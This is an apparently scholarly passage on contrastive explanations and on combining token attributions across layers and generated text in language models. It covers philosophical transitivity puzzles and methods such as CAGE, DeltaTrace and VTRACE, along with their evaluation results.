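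The alternative d* has to be the same in both links. Montminy and Russo (2015), in *A Defense of Causal Invariantism*, describe how Schaffer applied this requirement to the dog-bite example. The dog's biting rather than barking caused the terrorist to press with his left hand rather than his right. His pressing with his left hand rather than walking away caused the bomb to explode rather than remain intact. The alternative to pressing with the left hand changes from pressing with the right to walking away, so the rule does not apply.

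Using the same alternative in both links makes one of them false. If that alternative is pressing with the right hand, the choice of hand did not cause the explosion. If it is walking away, the bite did not cause the terrorist to press the button rather than leave. Schaffer also described a version in which the chain works, where the dog was supposed to bite off the terrorist's head. Biting his finger rather than his head caused him to press the button rather than die, and pressing it rather than dying caused the explosion. Biting his finger rather than his head therefore caused the explosion.

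A chain of contrastive explanations has matched foils if the foil of each step's effect is also the alternative assumed for the next step's cause. When there is only one route from the first cause to the final effect, matched foils are enough to make the chain valid. Suppose c determines d through a function f, and d alone determines e through a function g. The foils are then d* = f(c*) and e* = g(d*), so e* = g(f(c*)), which is what would have happened under c*. *Why so? or Why no?* (2009), which applies a definition of causation to database queries, finds that causation under that definition is not transitive in general, but is transitive where the original cause can reach the effect only through the intermediate one. That condition cannot be enough for variables with three or more values, because the dog bite example meets it and transitivity still fails. With only two values, there is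 just one alternative, so the foil cannot change between steps.

When c also influences the effect by a second, direct route, the effect is g(c, d), and matching d* is not enough. Someone who examines the second link alone will usually hold c fixed and compare g(c, d) with g(c, d*), but without c the effect would have been g(c*, d*). In the boulder case, both links use the same foil, the hiker standing upright instead of ducking. Standing upright would have killed him only because the boulder was coming. If it had never fallen, he would have stood upright and lived.

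The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022) illustrates the same difficulty with a two-bulb lamp. A switch sends power to one bulb or the other, and Filipa flips it from left to right. Her flipping it caused the right bulb to be on rather than off, and the right bulb's being on rather than off seems to have caused the room to be light rather than dark. But the left bulb would have lit the room if she had left the switch alone. Schaffer's rule holds in this case because he treats each event as belonging to only one possible world. "The right bulb is off" must then mean its being off in the world where Filipa didn't flip the switch. The left bulb lights the room in that world, so the second link is false.

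Under this defence, the foil of the second link includes everything else that would have been different without the original cause, and nobody can work that out by studying the second link alone. The rule is then close to a truth of logic, but checking its premises requires finding out what would have happened under c*, which was the original question.

Gallow (2022), in *How to Trace a Causal Process*, gives a procedure for doing this one step at a time. Each variable's alternative value helps determine the alternative values of the variables that depend on it, and a variable that depends on several others must take all their alternative values into account at once. In his example, a tornado destroys a house while Aunt Em shelters in the cellar. Being out of the cellar would have killed her if the house had still been destroyed. Without the tornado, she would have been out of the cellar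 but the house would have stood, and she would have lived, so the chain from the tornado to her survival breaks. Gallow proves that tracing every consequence this way gives exactly what would have happened under the alternative cause. He also allows some chains to leave out consequences that amount to nothing happening, such as a second assassin not acting. It is unclear what would count as nothing happening when a model writes text, since every step produces a token.

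Whether a chain is valid can also depend on its final foil. *Causes and Explanations*, by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, describes a patient, Billy, who is treated on Monday, so the doctor on Tuesday does not give him a second dose, which would have killed him. Monday's treatment caused him to be well on both mornings, but it did not cause him to be alive, because he would have been alive without it. Similarly, a prompt may explain why a model gave one correct answer rather than another without explaining why it answered correctly rather than incorrectly.

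### Objections to Schaffer's rule

Montminy and Russo deny that the dog-bite puzzle shows anything about hidden contrasts in the word "cause". In their view, Schaffer changed the story. In his version, the dog was supposed to bite off the terrorist's head, so there was a real chance that the bomb would not explode. That possibility was remote in the original version, which they accept as a true counterexample to transitivity. They suggest that causation seems transitive because people think of causes as passing something along, such as energy. That kind of causation is transitive, unlike making a difference.

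Much of this dispute concerns what ordinary causal sentences mean, and an explanation with explicit foils can avoid it. Someone who asks why a model wrote one word rather than another has stated the contrast, whether or not the word "cause" always conceals one. Both sides also agree that the original bite does not explain the explosion. The remaining question is which alternatives deserve attention. Hitchcock similarly argues that if we take seriously the possibility of the dog mauling the terrorist, we may well call the mere bite a cause of the explosion. For a language model, a foil's probability roughly measures how remote it is, although a user may still have an improbable foil in mind.

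Schaffer also worried that without transitivity nothing would link the events of a causal history. Montminy and Russo reply that the links remain. The bite led to the left-handed press, and the press led to the explosion, so the bite is part of the explosion's history without being one of its causes. Similarly, each line of a written argument may have influenced the next even though an early line made no difference to the conclusion.

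Other philosophers diagnose the dog bite differently. L. A. Paul argued that the bite caused one aspect of the action, its being left-handed, whereas the explosion depended on another, its being a button press. *Events and Their Counterparts* (McDonnell 2015) attributes such failures to shifts in which possible events we treat as versions of the same event. Hitchcock accepts that the dog bite can be described in Paul's way, but replies that the boulder would still be a counterexample. Paul's description is a useful warning for someone checking an explanation, because a prompt may determine how a model phrases a step while the answer depends only on what the step means.

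### A two-step example

The storm sentence from earlier can illustrate this. Suppose a prompt contains either the British spelling "harbour" (X = 1) or the American "harbor" (X = 0). The model describes the clouds as "grey" (a), "gray" (b) or "white" (c), and then answers yes or no when asked whether rain is likely. The scores below are invented logit differences.

| Output explained | Input compared | Difference with the actual input | Difference with the alternative | Effect |
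|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Grey" rather than "gray" | "Harbour" rather than "harbor" | +2 | −2 | 4 |
| Yes rather than no | "Grey" rather than "white" | +2 | −2 | 4 |
| Yes rather than no | "Grey" rather than "gray" | +2 | +2 | 0 |

Suppose too that the answer depends on the prompt only through the colour word, and that "white" has negligible probability under either spelling. With "harbour" in the prompt, the model writes "grey" with probability 0.88 and "gray" with probability 0.12. With "harbor", these probabilities are reversed. The spelling in the prompt has no effect on the answer, because "yes" has probability 0.88 after either "grey" or "gray".

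Someone who joined the first two rows would wrongly conclude that a British spelling strongly favoured yes. Both rows are correct, and each shows an effect of 4, but the foil for "grey" changes from "gray" to "white" between them, just as the alternative to the left-handed press changed. With "gray" as the foil in both steps, the effect on the answer is 0, and the chain gives the right result.

The two effects cannot simply be added, in any case, because one is a change in the score of a colour word and the other is a change in the score of an answer. The exact way to combine the steps uses probabilities. Write p₁(m) and p₀(m) for the probability of colour word m when X is 1 and 0. Then

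P(yes | X = 1) − P(yes | X = 0) = sum over m of [p₁(m) − p₀(m)] × P(yes | m)

The changes in probability sum to zero, so subtracting the same number from every P(yes | m) makes no difference. That number can be P(yes | r) for any word r:

P(yes | X = 1) − P(yes | X = 0) = sum over m of [p₁(m) − p₀(m)] × [P(yes | m) − P(yes | r)]

The word r is the foil in every term, but the choice of r does not change the total. If the only words are "grey" and "gray", and r is "gray", the total is a single product, 0.76 × 0 = 0. If the prompt had shifted the model between "grey" and "white" by the same amount, the product would have been 0.76 × 0.76 = 0.58, and the prompt would have explained the answer.

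A single matched pair can still miss an effect. Suppose that the probabilities of "grey", "gray" and "white" are 0.9, 0.1 and 0 with "harbour", and 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4 with "harbor". The chain that compares "grey" with "gray" still gives zero, but the probability of yes falls from 0.88 with "harbour" to 0.58 with "harbor" because "white" is now more likely. Matched foils make a chain correct only for the pair it compares, so the total effect has to include every word whose probability changed.

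The example also depends on the prompt affecting the answer only through the intermediate text. In a transformer, attention lets every new token draw directly on the prompt too. Attribution graphs have to include several routes for the same reason.

A direct route from the prompt to the answer can make a chain invalid even when the foils match. Suppose the question is whether the spelling in the passage is consistent, and yes has a logit difference of +2 when the two spellings agree and −2 when they clash. "Harbour" rather than "harbor" made the model write "grey" rather than "gray", with an effect of 4. After "harbour", writing "grey" rather than "gray" made it answer yes rather than no, also with an effect of 4. But the probability of yes is 0.79 with either prompt, because a model that reads "harbor" will usually write "gray" and be consistent too. The boulder case has the same structure.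 The second step needs a foil that includes the changed prompt, so the comparison should be between "harbour" with "grey" and "harbor" with "gray". Both give +2, so the effect is zero.

### Comparing two whole texts

One way around the problem is to compare two complete texts and let the model score each of them. Let y be the text the model produced, y′ another text of the same length T, and x the prompt. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prefix before it, so

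log [P(y | x) / P(y′ | x)] = sum over t from 1 to T of [log p(y_t | x, y_<t) − log p(y′_t | x, y′_<t)]

where y_<t stands for the tokens of y before position t. If the texts first differ at position k, every term before k is zero, because it subtracts a number from itself. At position k the prefixes are still the same, so the term is an ordinary logit difference between a fact and a foil. After k the two tokens follow different prefixes.

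"Can you stop the dog from barking at night" and "Can you stop the dog from crying all day" share their first six words, so the terms for those words would cancel even if they were part of the generated text. Suppose "barking" is 7.4 times as probable as "crying", "at" has a probability of 0.5 after "barking", and "all" has a probability of 0.1 after "crying". Suppose also that "night" and "day" then have probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8 in their respective sentences. The three remaining terms, which are the natural logs of the probability ratios, are 2.0, 1.6 and −1.4. They add up to 2.2, so the text about barking is roughly nine times as probable under the model as the text about crying.

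The sum is exact, but only the 2.0 can be used to answer the question "why this token rather than that one?". The 1.6 means that "at" was easier to predict after "barking" than "all" was after "crying", not that the model preferred "at" to "all" at any point. If both texts had continued with "at night", the later terms would have compared the same words after different prefixes. The contrast would then be between inputs, with the text about crying as the reference input.

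The softmax denominator cancels in the logit difference but not generally in the later terms, because it usually changes with the prefix. The same is true of an arbitrary amount that the network may add to all the logits. Subtracting raw logits across the two texts could therefore change the explanation without any change in the model's behaviour, so a method has to use log-probabilities from the point where the texts diverge.

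A stepwise explanation usually does something else. It keeps the text the model actually wrote and chooses a new foil at every position, such as "crying" for "barking", then "loudly" for "at", then "strangers" for "night". Adding these logit differences gives

log [P(y | x) / (product over t of p(f_t | x, y_<t))]

where f_t is the foil at position t. The denominator looks like the probability of a text, but it belongs to none. "Loudly" got its score after "barking", not after "crying", and "strangers" got its score after "barking at". Each foil starts its own alternative text, one word long, and the sum compares the real text with all of these fragments together. For a page of reasoning, the total would compare the page with hundreds of texts that the explanation never completes.

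Even a correct comparison of two texts may not answer the user's question. A user who asks why the model concluded that rain was likely usually wants to know why it reached that conclusion rather than another. The model could have reached either conclusion through an enormous number of texts, and the log-ratio compares only one text for each conclusion.

### When the steps do add up

The steps add up if one measures each of them by its effect on the final outcome. Let R be 1 if the finished text has the outcome of interest, such as the answer yes, and 0 otherwise. Let V_k be the expected value of R given the prompt and the first k tokens, with the model continuing from there in its usual way. V_0 is the probability of yes before the model has written anything. V_T is R itself, because the text is complete. Each intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so

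(V_1 − V_0) + (V_2 − V_1) + … + (V_T − V_(T−1)) = V_T − V_0

Suppose the model writes "grey" with probability 0.88 and "white" with probability 0.12, then answers yes with probability 0.88 after "grey" and 0.12 after "white". The probability of yes before the model writes anything, V_0, is 0.79. It rises to V_1 = 0.88 once the model has written "grey", and to V_2 = 1 once it has answered yes. "Grey" therefore contributes 0.09 and the answer itself 0.12, which add up to 0.21, the difference between V_2 and V_0. If the alternative to "grey" were "gray" instead of "white", and led to yes just as often as "grey", then "grey" would contribute nothing.

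This cancellation would work for any list of numbers with the same first and last entries, so the fact that the contributions add up is no evidence that they are meaningful. Their meaning comes from the definition of V. Before the model writes token k, its expected outcome is the average over every token it might write next:

V_(k−1) = sum over v of p(v) × V_k(v)

where p(v) is the probability of v after the current prefix and V_k(v) is the expected outcome if the model writes v. The contribution of the token that the model did write, y_k, is therefore

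V_k − V_(k−1) = sum over v of p(v) × [V_k(y_k) − V_k(v)]

At each step, the foil is an average over the tokens the model might have written there, weighted by their probabilities, with each token followed by the model's own continuation. The same average over alternatives appears when a gradient method explains why the model chose a token, using the token's log-probability, whereas here we compare what each token leads to.

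With this foil, a token that the model was certain to write contributes nothing. If the model always wrote "grey" after this prompt, for example, V_1 would equal V_0 even if "white" would have reversed the answer. When the program always selects the most probable token, every V_k is the same and all the contributions are zero. The answer is then explained entirely by V_0, which depends on the prompt. A user who wants to know why a deterministic model answered yes must therefore name an alternative that the model would not have produced, or ask about a different prompt. Estimating the values by resampling also takes many runs from every prefix, because V_k is an average over possible continuations.

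Sham Kakade and John Langford published a more general result in 2002, now known as the performance difference lemma. It comes from reinforcement learning, where a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A language model is a policy whose actions are tokens. Let J(π) be the average outcome under policy π, and let V_k be the expected outcome if π continues after the first k tokens. For texts of finite length with one outcome at the end, the lemma becomes

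J(π′) − J(π) = average over texts from π′ of [sum over k of (V_k − V_(k−1))]

The proof uses the sum above, in which the contributions for any one text add up to R − V_0. Averaging R over the texts from π′ gives J(π′), and V_0 is J(π). π′ generates the text, but π determines the values, so the foil at each step is what π would have generated after the same prefix, with π also continuing to the end.

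The two policies can be one model with two prompts. In the example about consistent spelling, let π have "harbor" in its prompt and π′ have "harbour". The texts from π′ usually contain "grey", which clashes with "harbor", so the colour word contributes −0.58 on average. The answer contributes +0.58, because "grey" is consistent with the prompt of π′ but not with that of π. These two effects cancel, giving the correct total of zero. The colour word's contribution alone would have been misleading in either direction.

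How the total divides among the steps still depends on which policy supplies the foils. If the texts come from the model with "harbor" and the values from the one with "harbour", the lemma gives J(π) − J(π′). Reversing the signs gives +0.58 for the colour word and −0.58 for the answer, the opposite of the previous division. The lemma guarantees the total, but the explainer still has to choose the baseline, just as they have to choose the foil in the other methods.

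These contributions measure what a token did to the outcome. They leave open why the model wrote it. For a very small change to the prompt, one can combine the two exactly, provided that the outcome depends only on the generated text:

∇V_0 = average over texts of [sum over k of (V_k − V_(k−1)) × ∇ log p(y_k | x, y_<k)]

Here ∇ is the gradient with respect to the prompt's embeddings, with the generated tokens held fixed. The gradient of the log-probability explains why the model wrote token k rather than its alternatives. The difference V_k − V_(k−1) measures the token's effect compared with the same alternatives, weighted in the same proportions, so the foils match at every step. The formula also includes direct routes from the prompt, because every token's probability, including the answer's, depends on the prompt. Reinforcement learning researchers use the same formula to train models,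 but they take the gradient with respect to the model's weights.

The formula holds for the average over all the texts that the model might write. A single text is only one sample, and its sum can even have the wrong sign. A user who has only one transcript and a contrastive explanation for each of its tokens lacks both the values V_k and the other texts.

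## Combining attributions across layers and generated tokens

Explaining a written answer means tracing influence through the layers that produce each token and through the tokens the model has already generated.

### Why layers are easier

Attributions combine fairly easily across layers because the contrast is set once for the whole network. When LRP passes the logit difference between "barking" and "crying" back through the network, a neuron with a relevance of 0.3 accounts for 0.3 of that difference, whichever layer it is in. LRP's rules add up the contributions from every route through the network. Tan and colleagues' layer graphs work this way.

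Combining attributions is harder when the stages are separate models, such as a neural network whose output feeds a decision tree. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (Chen, Lundberg and Lee, 2021) gives a rule for this case. A feature's Shapley value is the change in output when that feature switches from its baseline value to its real value, averaged over every order in which the features can be switched one at a time. Under the rule, the scores at each stage must add up to the change in that stage's output between the baseline and the real input. Both inputs must also run through the whole series, so that each model's baseline is whatever the earlier models produce from the original baseline.

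Suppose the first model's output rises from 1 on the baseline input to 5 on the real one, and the word "storm" accounts for 3 of the 4 points and "winter" for 1. If the rise from 1 to 5 adds 2 to the second model's output, "storm" gets 2 × 3/4 = 1.5 and "winter" gets 0.5. Explaining the second model by comparing 5 with 0 would make the result wrong, because neither word caused the rise from 0 to 1. The second model's baseline must therefore be the first model's output on the baseline input, which is the numerical version of requiring matched foils.

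This procedure gives the right totals in both philosophical counterexamples. The dog bite changes P from 1 to 2, but the explosion has the value 1 in both cases, so P passes back a score of zero. The falling boulder endangers the hiker and makes him duck. The Shapley values are −0.5 for the danger and +0.5 for ducking, and both are passed back to the boulder, where they sum to zero. The totals are exact, although for complex models the division among the inputs only approximates the true Shapley values.

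Running a network on the baseline input gives the alternative value of every neuron. Alternatives for generated tokens are harder to find, because the model may respond to a different prompt with a different sentence of a different length, and then the twentieth token of one text has no counterpart in the other.

Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaTrace*, avoid this difficulty by keeping the response fixed. They run the model on the same response twice, once after the real prompt x and once after a prompt x′ in which end-of-sequence tokens replace the words to be explained. They then divide the change in the response's log-probability among those words:

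ΔF = log P(y | x) − log P(y | x′)

where y is the whole response, including any reasoning. Gradients alone would not give scores that add up to ΔF. If an operation squares its input and the input rises from 1 to 3, the gradient at 3 is 6, which predicts a rise of 12, but the output rises only from 1 to 9. DeltaTrace uses the average slope between the two runs, 8/2 = 4, which gives exactly 8. When an operation multiplies two numbers that both change, as attention does, the method splits their joint effect equally between them.

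DeltaTrace gives signed scores, but it compares two prompts and has no foil. One could add a foil by scoring a second response in the same way and subtracting its scores from those of the first. The differences would add up to the change that the masked words made to the log-ratio of the two responses' probabilities, so they would explain a contrast between whole texts.

Even within a single prediction, attribution scores may fail to add up if the network makes all-or-nothing choices. In *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) tested Integrated Gradients on a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer sends a token to only a few of its many sub-networks, called experts. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one, and the resulting scores should sum to the change in the output. The median error was 121% of that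 change with 50 points along the path, and still 47% with 200 points. The model kept switching experts along the path, and gradients do not capture the resulting jumps in the output. When Nguyen fixed the choice of experts, the error with 200 points fell to 17%.

### Adding up the explanations of separate tokens

The simplest way to explain several generated tokens together is to explain each one separately and add up the scores. This is valid for explaining why the model gave a certain probability to an entire response, because the log-probabilities of the tokens add up to the log-probability of the response.

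Adding attribution scores across generated tokens fails when the question is about the answer alone. Suppose a prompt mentions 12 boxes of 8 pens, and the model writes "12 × 8 = 96" and then "The answer is 96". The model can copy the final number from the line above, so erasing "12" from the prompt might hardly affect it. "12" would then get a score near zero, even though the model would have calculated something else without it. Adding the scores for the calculation would count the influence of "12", but it would also count whatever influenced the calculation's wording.

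With contrastive scores, the sum also combines scores for different comparisons. If the model wrote "grey" rather than "white" and then "yes" rather than "no", an input word with a total of 3 may have contributed 3 to the first choice and 0 to the second, or −1 to the first and 4 to the second. Averaging has the same problem and also makes scores smaller in long responses, where a few decisive tokens are averaged with hundreds of routine ones.

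An explainer can recover some of the missing influence by treating the generated tokens as inputs too. But someone reading the scores may then commit what Nguyen calls the self-attribution fallacy, which is to conclude from high scores on the model's own earlier words that the prompt mattered little. For example, someone investigating a false statement in a summary might see that the preceding words of the summary received most of the score and wrongly rule out the source document as a cause.

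In short answers to 120 factual questions, the generated tokens received 29% of the total absolute score and the question 25%. The system prompt received 10%, and the remaining 36% went to formatting tokens, especially the start-of-text marker. Nguyen then held the generated tokens fixed and attributed each prediction to the prompt alone. This changed how the prompt tokens ranked relative to each other. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.63, and on average they shared only 56% of their top five tokens.

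Nguyen proposes stating the question in full before computing anything. His "attribution contract" specifies the score to explain, what stays fixed, the output, how the model generates it, and which tokens can receive credit. A foil would be part of the score. Changing only the score had about as large an effect as holding the generated tokens fixed. Rankings based on the logit and the log-probability of the same token had a correlation of 0.57. This fits the earlier derivation, in which the log-probability includes an average over all foils and the logit does not.

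Holding the generated text fixed has its own drawback, because it leaves out any effect the prompt has through that text. In the pens example, it counts only the prompt's direct effect on the final "96", not its effect through the calculation. Nguyen acknowledges that such scores add up to the prompt's contribution given the text so far, rather than to its whole effect.

### CAGE

Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, try to include the indirect routes. Their method, CAGE, turns the explanations of single tokens into a graph and follows influence back through the generated text to the prompt. It has four steps:

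1. Score every earlier token, in both the prompt and the response, for its influence on each generated token. The scores form a table with one row per generated token.
2. Replace every negative score with zero.
3. Divide each row by its total, so that the row sums to 1.
4. Add up the influence along every path from a prompt token to the output in question.

If A is the table after the third step, extended with rows of zeros for the prompt tokens, the total influence is

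A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix. A holds the direct influences, A² the influences that pass through one intermediate token, A³ those that pass through two, and so on. The series ends because a token can depend only on earlier ones.

CAGE can use scores from any attribution method, so it could use contrastive ones. Suppose a prompt mentions a "winter storm" and asks whether to take an umbrella, and the model's response includes "grey", "rain" and "yes". These invented scores show how much each column's word influences each output.

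| Output and foil | storm | winter | grey | rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Grey" rather than "white" | 3 | 1 | | |
| "Rain" rather than "snow" | 1 | −1 | 3 | |
| "Yes" rather than "no" | 0 | −2 | 1 | 4 |

"Winter" makes "rain" less likely relative to "snow", and it counts against taking an umbrella. CAGE replaces both negative scores with zero and normalises the rows:

| Output | storm | winter | grey | rain |
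|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Grey" | 0.75 | 0.25 | | |
| "Rain" | 0.25 | 0 | 0.75 | |
| "Yes" | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The total influence of "storm" on "rain" is 0.25 directly plus 0.75 × 0.75 through "grey", or 0.8125. Its total influence on "yes" is therefore 0.2 × 0.75 + 0.8 × 0.8125 = 0.80. The same calculation gives 0.20 for "winter", so the influences of the two prompt words add up to 1. One can think of 0.80 as the probability that a random walk that starts at "yes" and steps back through the table until it reaches the prompt ends at "storm".

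"Winter" thus gets a modest positive score for "yes", although its only direct effect was to favour "no". The positive score comes through "grey", because "winter" helped to make the clouds grey rather than white. Negative scores matter more in a contrastive explanation than in an ordinary one, because they are evidence for the foil. The second step of CAGE removes them all, so the final scores can't show that a word favoured the foil.

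The third step also removes the overall size of the scores. If every score for "rain" were a hundred times smaller, its normalised row would be the same, and "rain" would pass on just as much influence. A word that the model barely preferred to its foil therefore looks as well explained as one that it strongly preferred. If no earlier token had a positive score, the row would sum to zero and could not be normalised.

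### Coverage and deletion tests

Walker and Ewetz compared CAGE with simple summing, using five attribution methods and four Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. None of the five methods used a named foil. One replaced each sentence with end-of-sequence tokens and recorded how far the log-probability of the output fell.

One test used arithmetic word problems with the sentence "Unrelated sentence." inserted as a distraction. A relevant sentence counted as covered if its share of the total score was between 0.5 and 1.5 times what it would get if the relevant sentences split the score equally. CAGE had better coverage in 17 of 20 comparisons, with an average gain of 40%. The gain averaged about 87% for the two attribution methods that replace text and measure the effect on the output's probability, but only about 9% for the other three.

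The measure has a serious weakness, because an explanation can achieve perfect coverage by giving every sentence the same score, including the distractions. This would have worked in one of the paper's examples, where the relevant sentences are the odd-numbered ones, so there are at least as many of them as distractions. The measure also penalises a faithful explanation of a model that relied mostly on one sentence. CAGE spreads credit along many paths, so some of its gain may come from scoring sentences more evenly.

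The deletion tests are better evidence because they measure the model's behaviour. Walker and Ewetz removed the prompt's sentences one after another, starting with the highest-scoring, and recorded the probability of the original output each time. The area under the resulting curve is smaller if the explanation ranked the important sentences first. They used two versions of this measure, RISE and MAS. MAS also accounts for the sizes of the scores. CAGE did better than summing in all 120 comparisons, which covered the arithmetic problems, a set of multi-step questions about texts, and a task of repeating some of the facts in the prompt. The average improvement in each set of comparisons was between 11% and 16%.

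Indirect influence through the generated text therefore seems to matter, and CAGE captures some of it. But like Tan and colleagues' masking test, a deletion test doesn't show which alternative becomes more probable.

### What the ablation shows about negative scores

Walker and Ewetz defend removing negative scores by arguing that these scores make the calculation unstable, with signs flipping and values cancelling or growing very large. The raw scores do grow in the umbrella example. The scores for "yes" add up to a logit difference of 3, but following them along every path without normalising gives "storm" a score of 43 and "winter" a score of 7.

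A sign flip can be correct, however. If a word made a step less likely, and that step would have counted against the answer, then the word helped the answer, and the product of the two negative attributions should be positive. This requires both links to use the same foil for the step. When the foils differ, neither the sign nor the size of the product means much.

To justify their design, they tested two simpler versions of CAGE on 100 of the multi-step questions. One removed negative scores and the other kept the raw signed scores. Neither normalised the rows. The table gives the RISE results, where lower is better. "Perturbation" is the method that replaces sentences, and "attention × IG" multiplies attention weights by Integrated Gradients scores.

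| Model and method | Full CAGE | Unnormalised, no negatives | Unnormalised, signed | Summing, no negatives | Summing, signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B, perturbation | 0.186 | 0.212 | 0.214 | 0.241 | 0.246 |
| Qwen 3 8B, attention × IG | 0.351 | 0.346 | 0.354 | 0.364 | 0.364 |
| Qwen 3 14B, perturbation | 0.139 | 0.183 | 0.180 | 0.179 | 0.182 |

Signed propagation did better than signed summing in every row, most clearly with perturbation on the 8B model, where it scored 0.214 against 0.246 (lower is better). An illustration in the paper shows signed propagation removing the influence of important sentences, but on average it still did better than ignoring the indirect routes.

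The table also suggests that normalising accounts for most of CAGE's advantage. With perturbation on the 8B model, removing negative scores improved the result by only 0.002, and normalising improved it by a further 0.026. On the 14B model, removing negative scores made the result slightly worse. Removing them helped more on MAS, where the 14B result improved from 0.254 to 0.205.

Walker and Ewetz conclude that relaxing either constraint consistently makes the results worse. But in the second row, the unnormalised version scored slightly better than full CAGE (0.346 against 0.351). The difference is small, and 100 questions are too few to show which is better. On the 14B model, the unnormalised version without negatives was slightly worse than summing the same scores.

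None of these tests kept the signs while normalising the rows, so they didn't isolate the effect of the signs. One way to do both is to divide each row by the sum of its absolute scores. Total influence then never exceeds 1 in absolute value, however many signs flip. In the umbrella example, this gives "storm" 0.48 and "winter" −0.28, so "winter" correctly counts against "yes" instead of for it. It is not known whether this version would do better in deletion tests.

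Keeping the signs would not fix the mismatch between foils. The explanation of "grey" compares it with other colour words that the model might have written there, but when CAGE uses perturbation, it measures the influence of "grey" on a later token by blanking "grey" out. In the earlier example of "harbour" and "harbor", CAGE would attribute all of the influence on the answer to the spelling if no other word had any, although the spelling's true effect was zero.

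CAGE would get the boulder case wrong too. If we remove one cause at a time, the boulder's direct effect on the hiker's survival is zero, because he has already ducked. Ducking has an effect of 1 on his survival, and the boulder has an effect of 1 on his ducking, so the graph attributes his survival to the boulder. None of these scores is negative, so keeping the signs would make no difference. The error comes from giving ducking a fixed influence, when it matters only if the boulder is falling.

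Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026), in *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, propose a way to measure such dependence. They keep one input in place, remove others, and record how its attribution score changes. They also warn against applying an attribution method to its own output. Suppose a model computes x₁ + x₁x₂², with x₁ = 1, x₂ = 2 and a baseline of zero. x₁ contributes 1 on its own, and the other 4 points need both inputs. Taking the Shapley value of x₁'s Shapley value gives x₁ an individual effect of 2, which includes a quarter of the joint effect, while their method gives 1. Applying their method to every link in a page of reasoning would need far more computation, but it could show which links depend on other parts of the text.

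### FlashTrace and VTRACE

Two methods from 2026 also follow influence back through generated tokens. FlashTrace, by Wenbo Pan and colleagues, first attributes a stretch of output to all the earlier tokens. It then attributes the score that generated tokens received to still earlier tokens, and repeats this step for a limited number of rounds. *Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces VTRACE, a method for models that take images as well as text, which adds up all the paths of influence at once.

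In one example from Yuan and colleagues, a police officer's cap was important evidence for the answer, but the model had already described it in words such as "badge" while reasoning. When they counted only direct influence on the answer, the cap ranked 164th of 176 image patches. Following the single strongest path raised it to 51st, and adding up all the paths raised it to 2nd, so many weak paths together can evidently carry more influence than one strong path.

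VTRACE uses nearly the same formula as CAGE:

R = γW + γ²W² + γ³W³ + … = (I − γW)⁻¹ − I

W is the table of direct influences between tokens, and the constant γ weights paths by their length. The weighting matters because two tokens with n others between them have 2ⁿ possible paths connecting them. CAGE makes every row sum to 1, whereas VTRACE divides the whole table by its largest entry, so a token with weak influences passes on less. VTRACE then adjusts the balance between image and text by masking each and measuring how much the probability of the response falls.

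VTRACE also discards negative scores, and its links are even less informative about the choice between two words. Each link measures how closely the direction of the vector an earlier token sends through attention matches that of the receiving token's whole attention update. That update may favour one word, its foil or neither. A strong link means that the earlier token helped shape the later token's internal state, but it does not explain why the model wrote one word rather than another.

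Yuan and colleagues tested VTRACE on six sets of questions about images. When they counted only direct influence, the average area under the deletion curve rose from 0.187 to 0.273, where lower is better. In the reverse test, which restores the highest-scoring tokens first and measures how quickly the response recovers, the average fell from 0.610 to 0.470, where higher is better. Like the results for CAGE, these suggest that indirect influence is substantial. VTRACE did about equally well when the model answered correctly and when it answered incorrectly, with deletion scores of 0.171 and 0.176. Finding the words and image patches behind a response is therefore a different task from finding out why the response was wrong.

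A method can keep the signs and still do well on deletion tests. DeltaTrace ranks words by signed scores and does not multiply influences from token to token. On Qwen3-8B, it had better (lower) RISE scores than FlashTrace on 10 of 13 sets of tasks, including 0.232 against 0.349 on mathematics problems. FlashTrace was better on the other three, which asked the model to look up several items at once. The comparison comes from the paper that introduced DeltaTrace, and it scored the original response for both methods instead of letting the model write a new one.

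### One contrast across many steps

Another way to combine steps is to use the same fact and foil at each one. Aswal and Hudelot (2026) did this with a diffusion language model in *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models*. This kind of model starts with placeholders and replaces them with words over a series of steps, in no fixed order. Their method, DLIG, applies Integrated Gradients at a chosen layer and step, comparing the network's internal values with and without the prompt while keeping the text generated so far.

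They used puzzles with invented words. A prompt might state that Rex is a jelpus, that every jelpus is a tumpus, and so on, and then ask whether Rex is a rompus or a lempus. At 11 points in the process, they scored each prompt token for its effect on the correct sentence, "Rex is a rompus", and subtracted its effect on the foil, "Rex is a lempus". With Integrated Gradients, this subtraction gives a valid attribution of the difference between the two sentences' log-probabilities. The foil never changes, and the scores at different steps measure the same contrast for different partial texts.

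Aswal and Hudelot thought the model might fail because it relied on irrelevant facts. They compared 286 successes with 69 failures, leaving out 145 puzzles in which the model named the wrong subject or a word that was not one of the options. In the successes, the chain of facts leading to the right answer received a share of the positive scores that was 0.150 higher than its share of the tokens. In the failures, this gap was 0.138, which was not a statistically significant difference. They conclude that the model found the right facts even when it answered wrongly, and that its errors came from how it used them.

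Some of their results make this less certain. When the model failed, the scores also concentrated on the facts it had cited in its reasoning, which often overlapped with the correct chain. Where the two differed, the scores were not significantly higher for either one. The model also had only 355 million parameters, and Aswal and Hudelot present the attributions as hypotheses that need testing by intervention.

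A fixed target can also distort the comparison. In a separate task, the model had to fill in the missing middle sentence of a story. Aswal and Hudelot correlated the influence of the surrounding sentences with the quality of the sentence the model wrote. The correlation was 0.197 when they explained the probability of the correct sentence throughout, but only 0.013 when they explained whatever the model had written so far. They suspect the first figure is higher because a model that is about to write something close to the correct sentence responds more strongly to that sentence, regardless of how much it used the context. A foil the model was never close to producing might cause a similar distortion.

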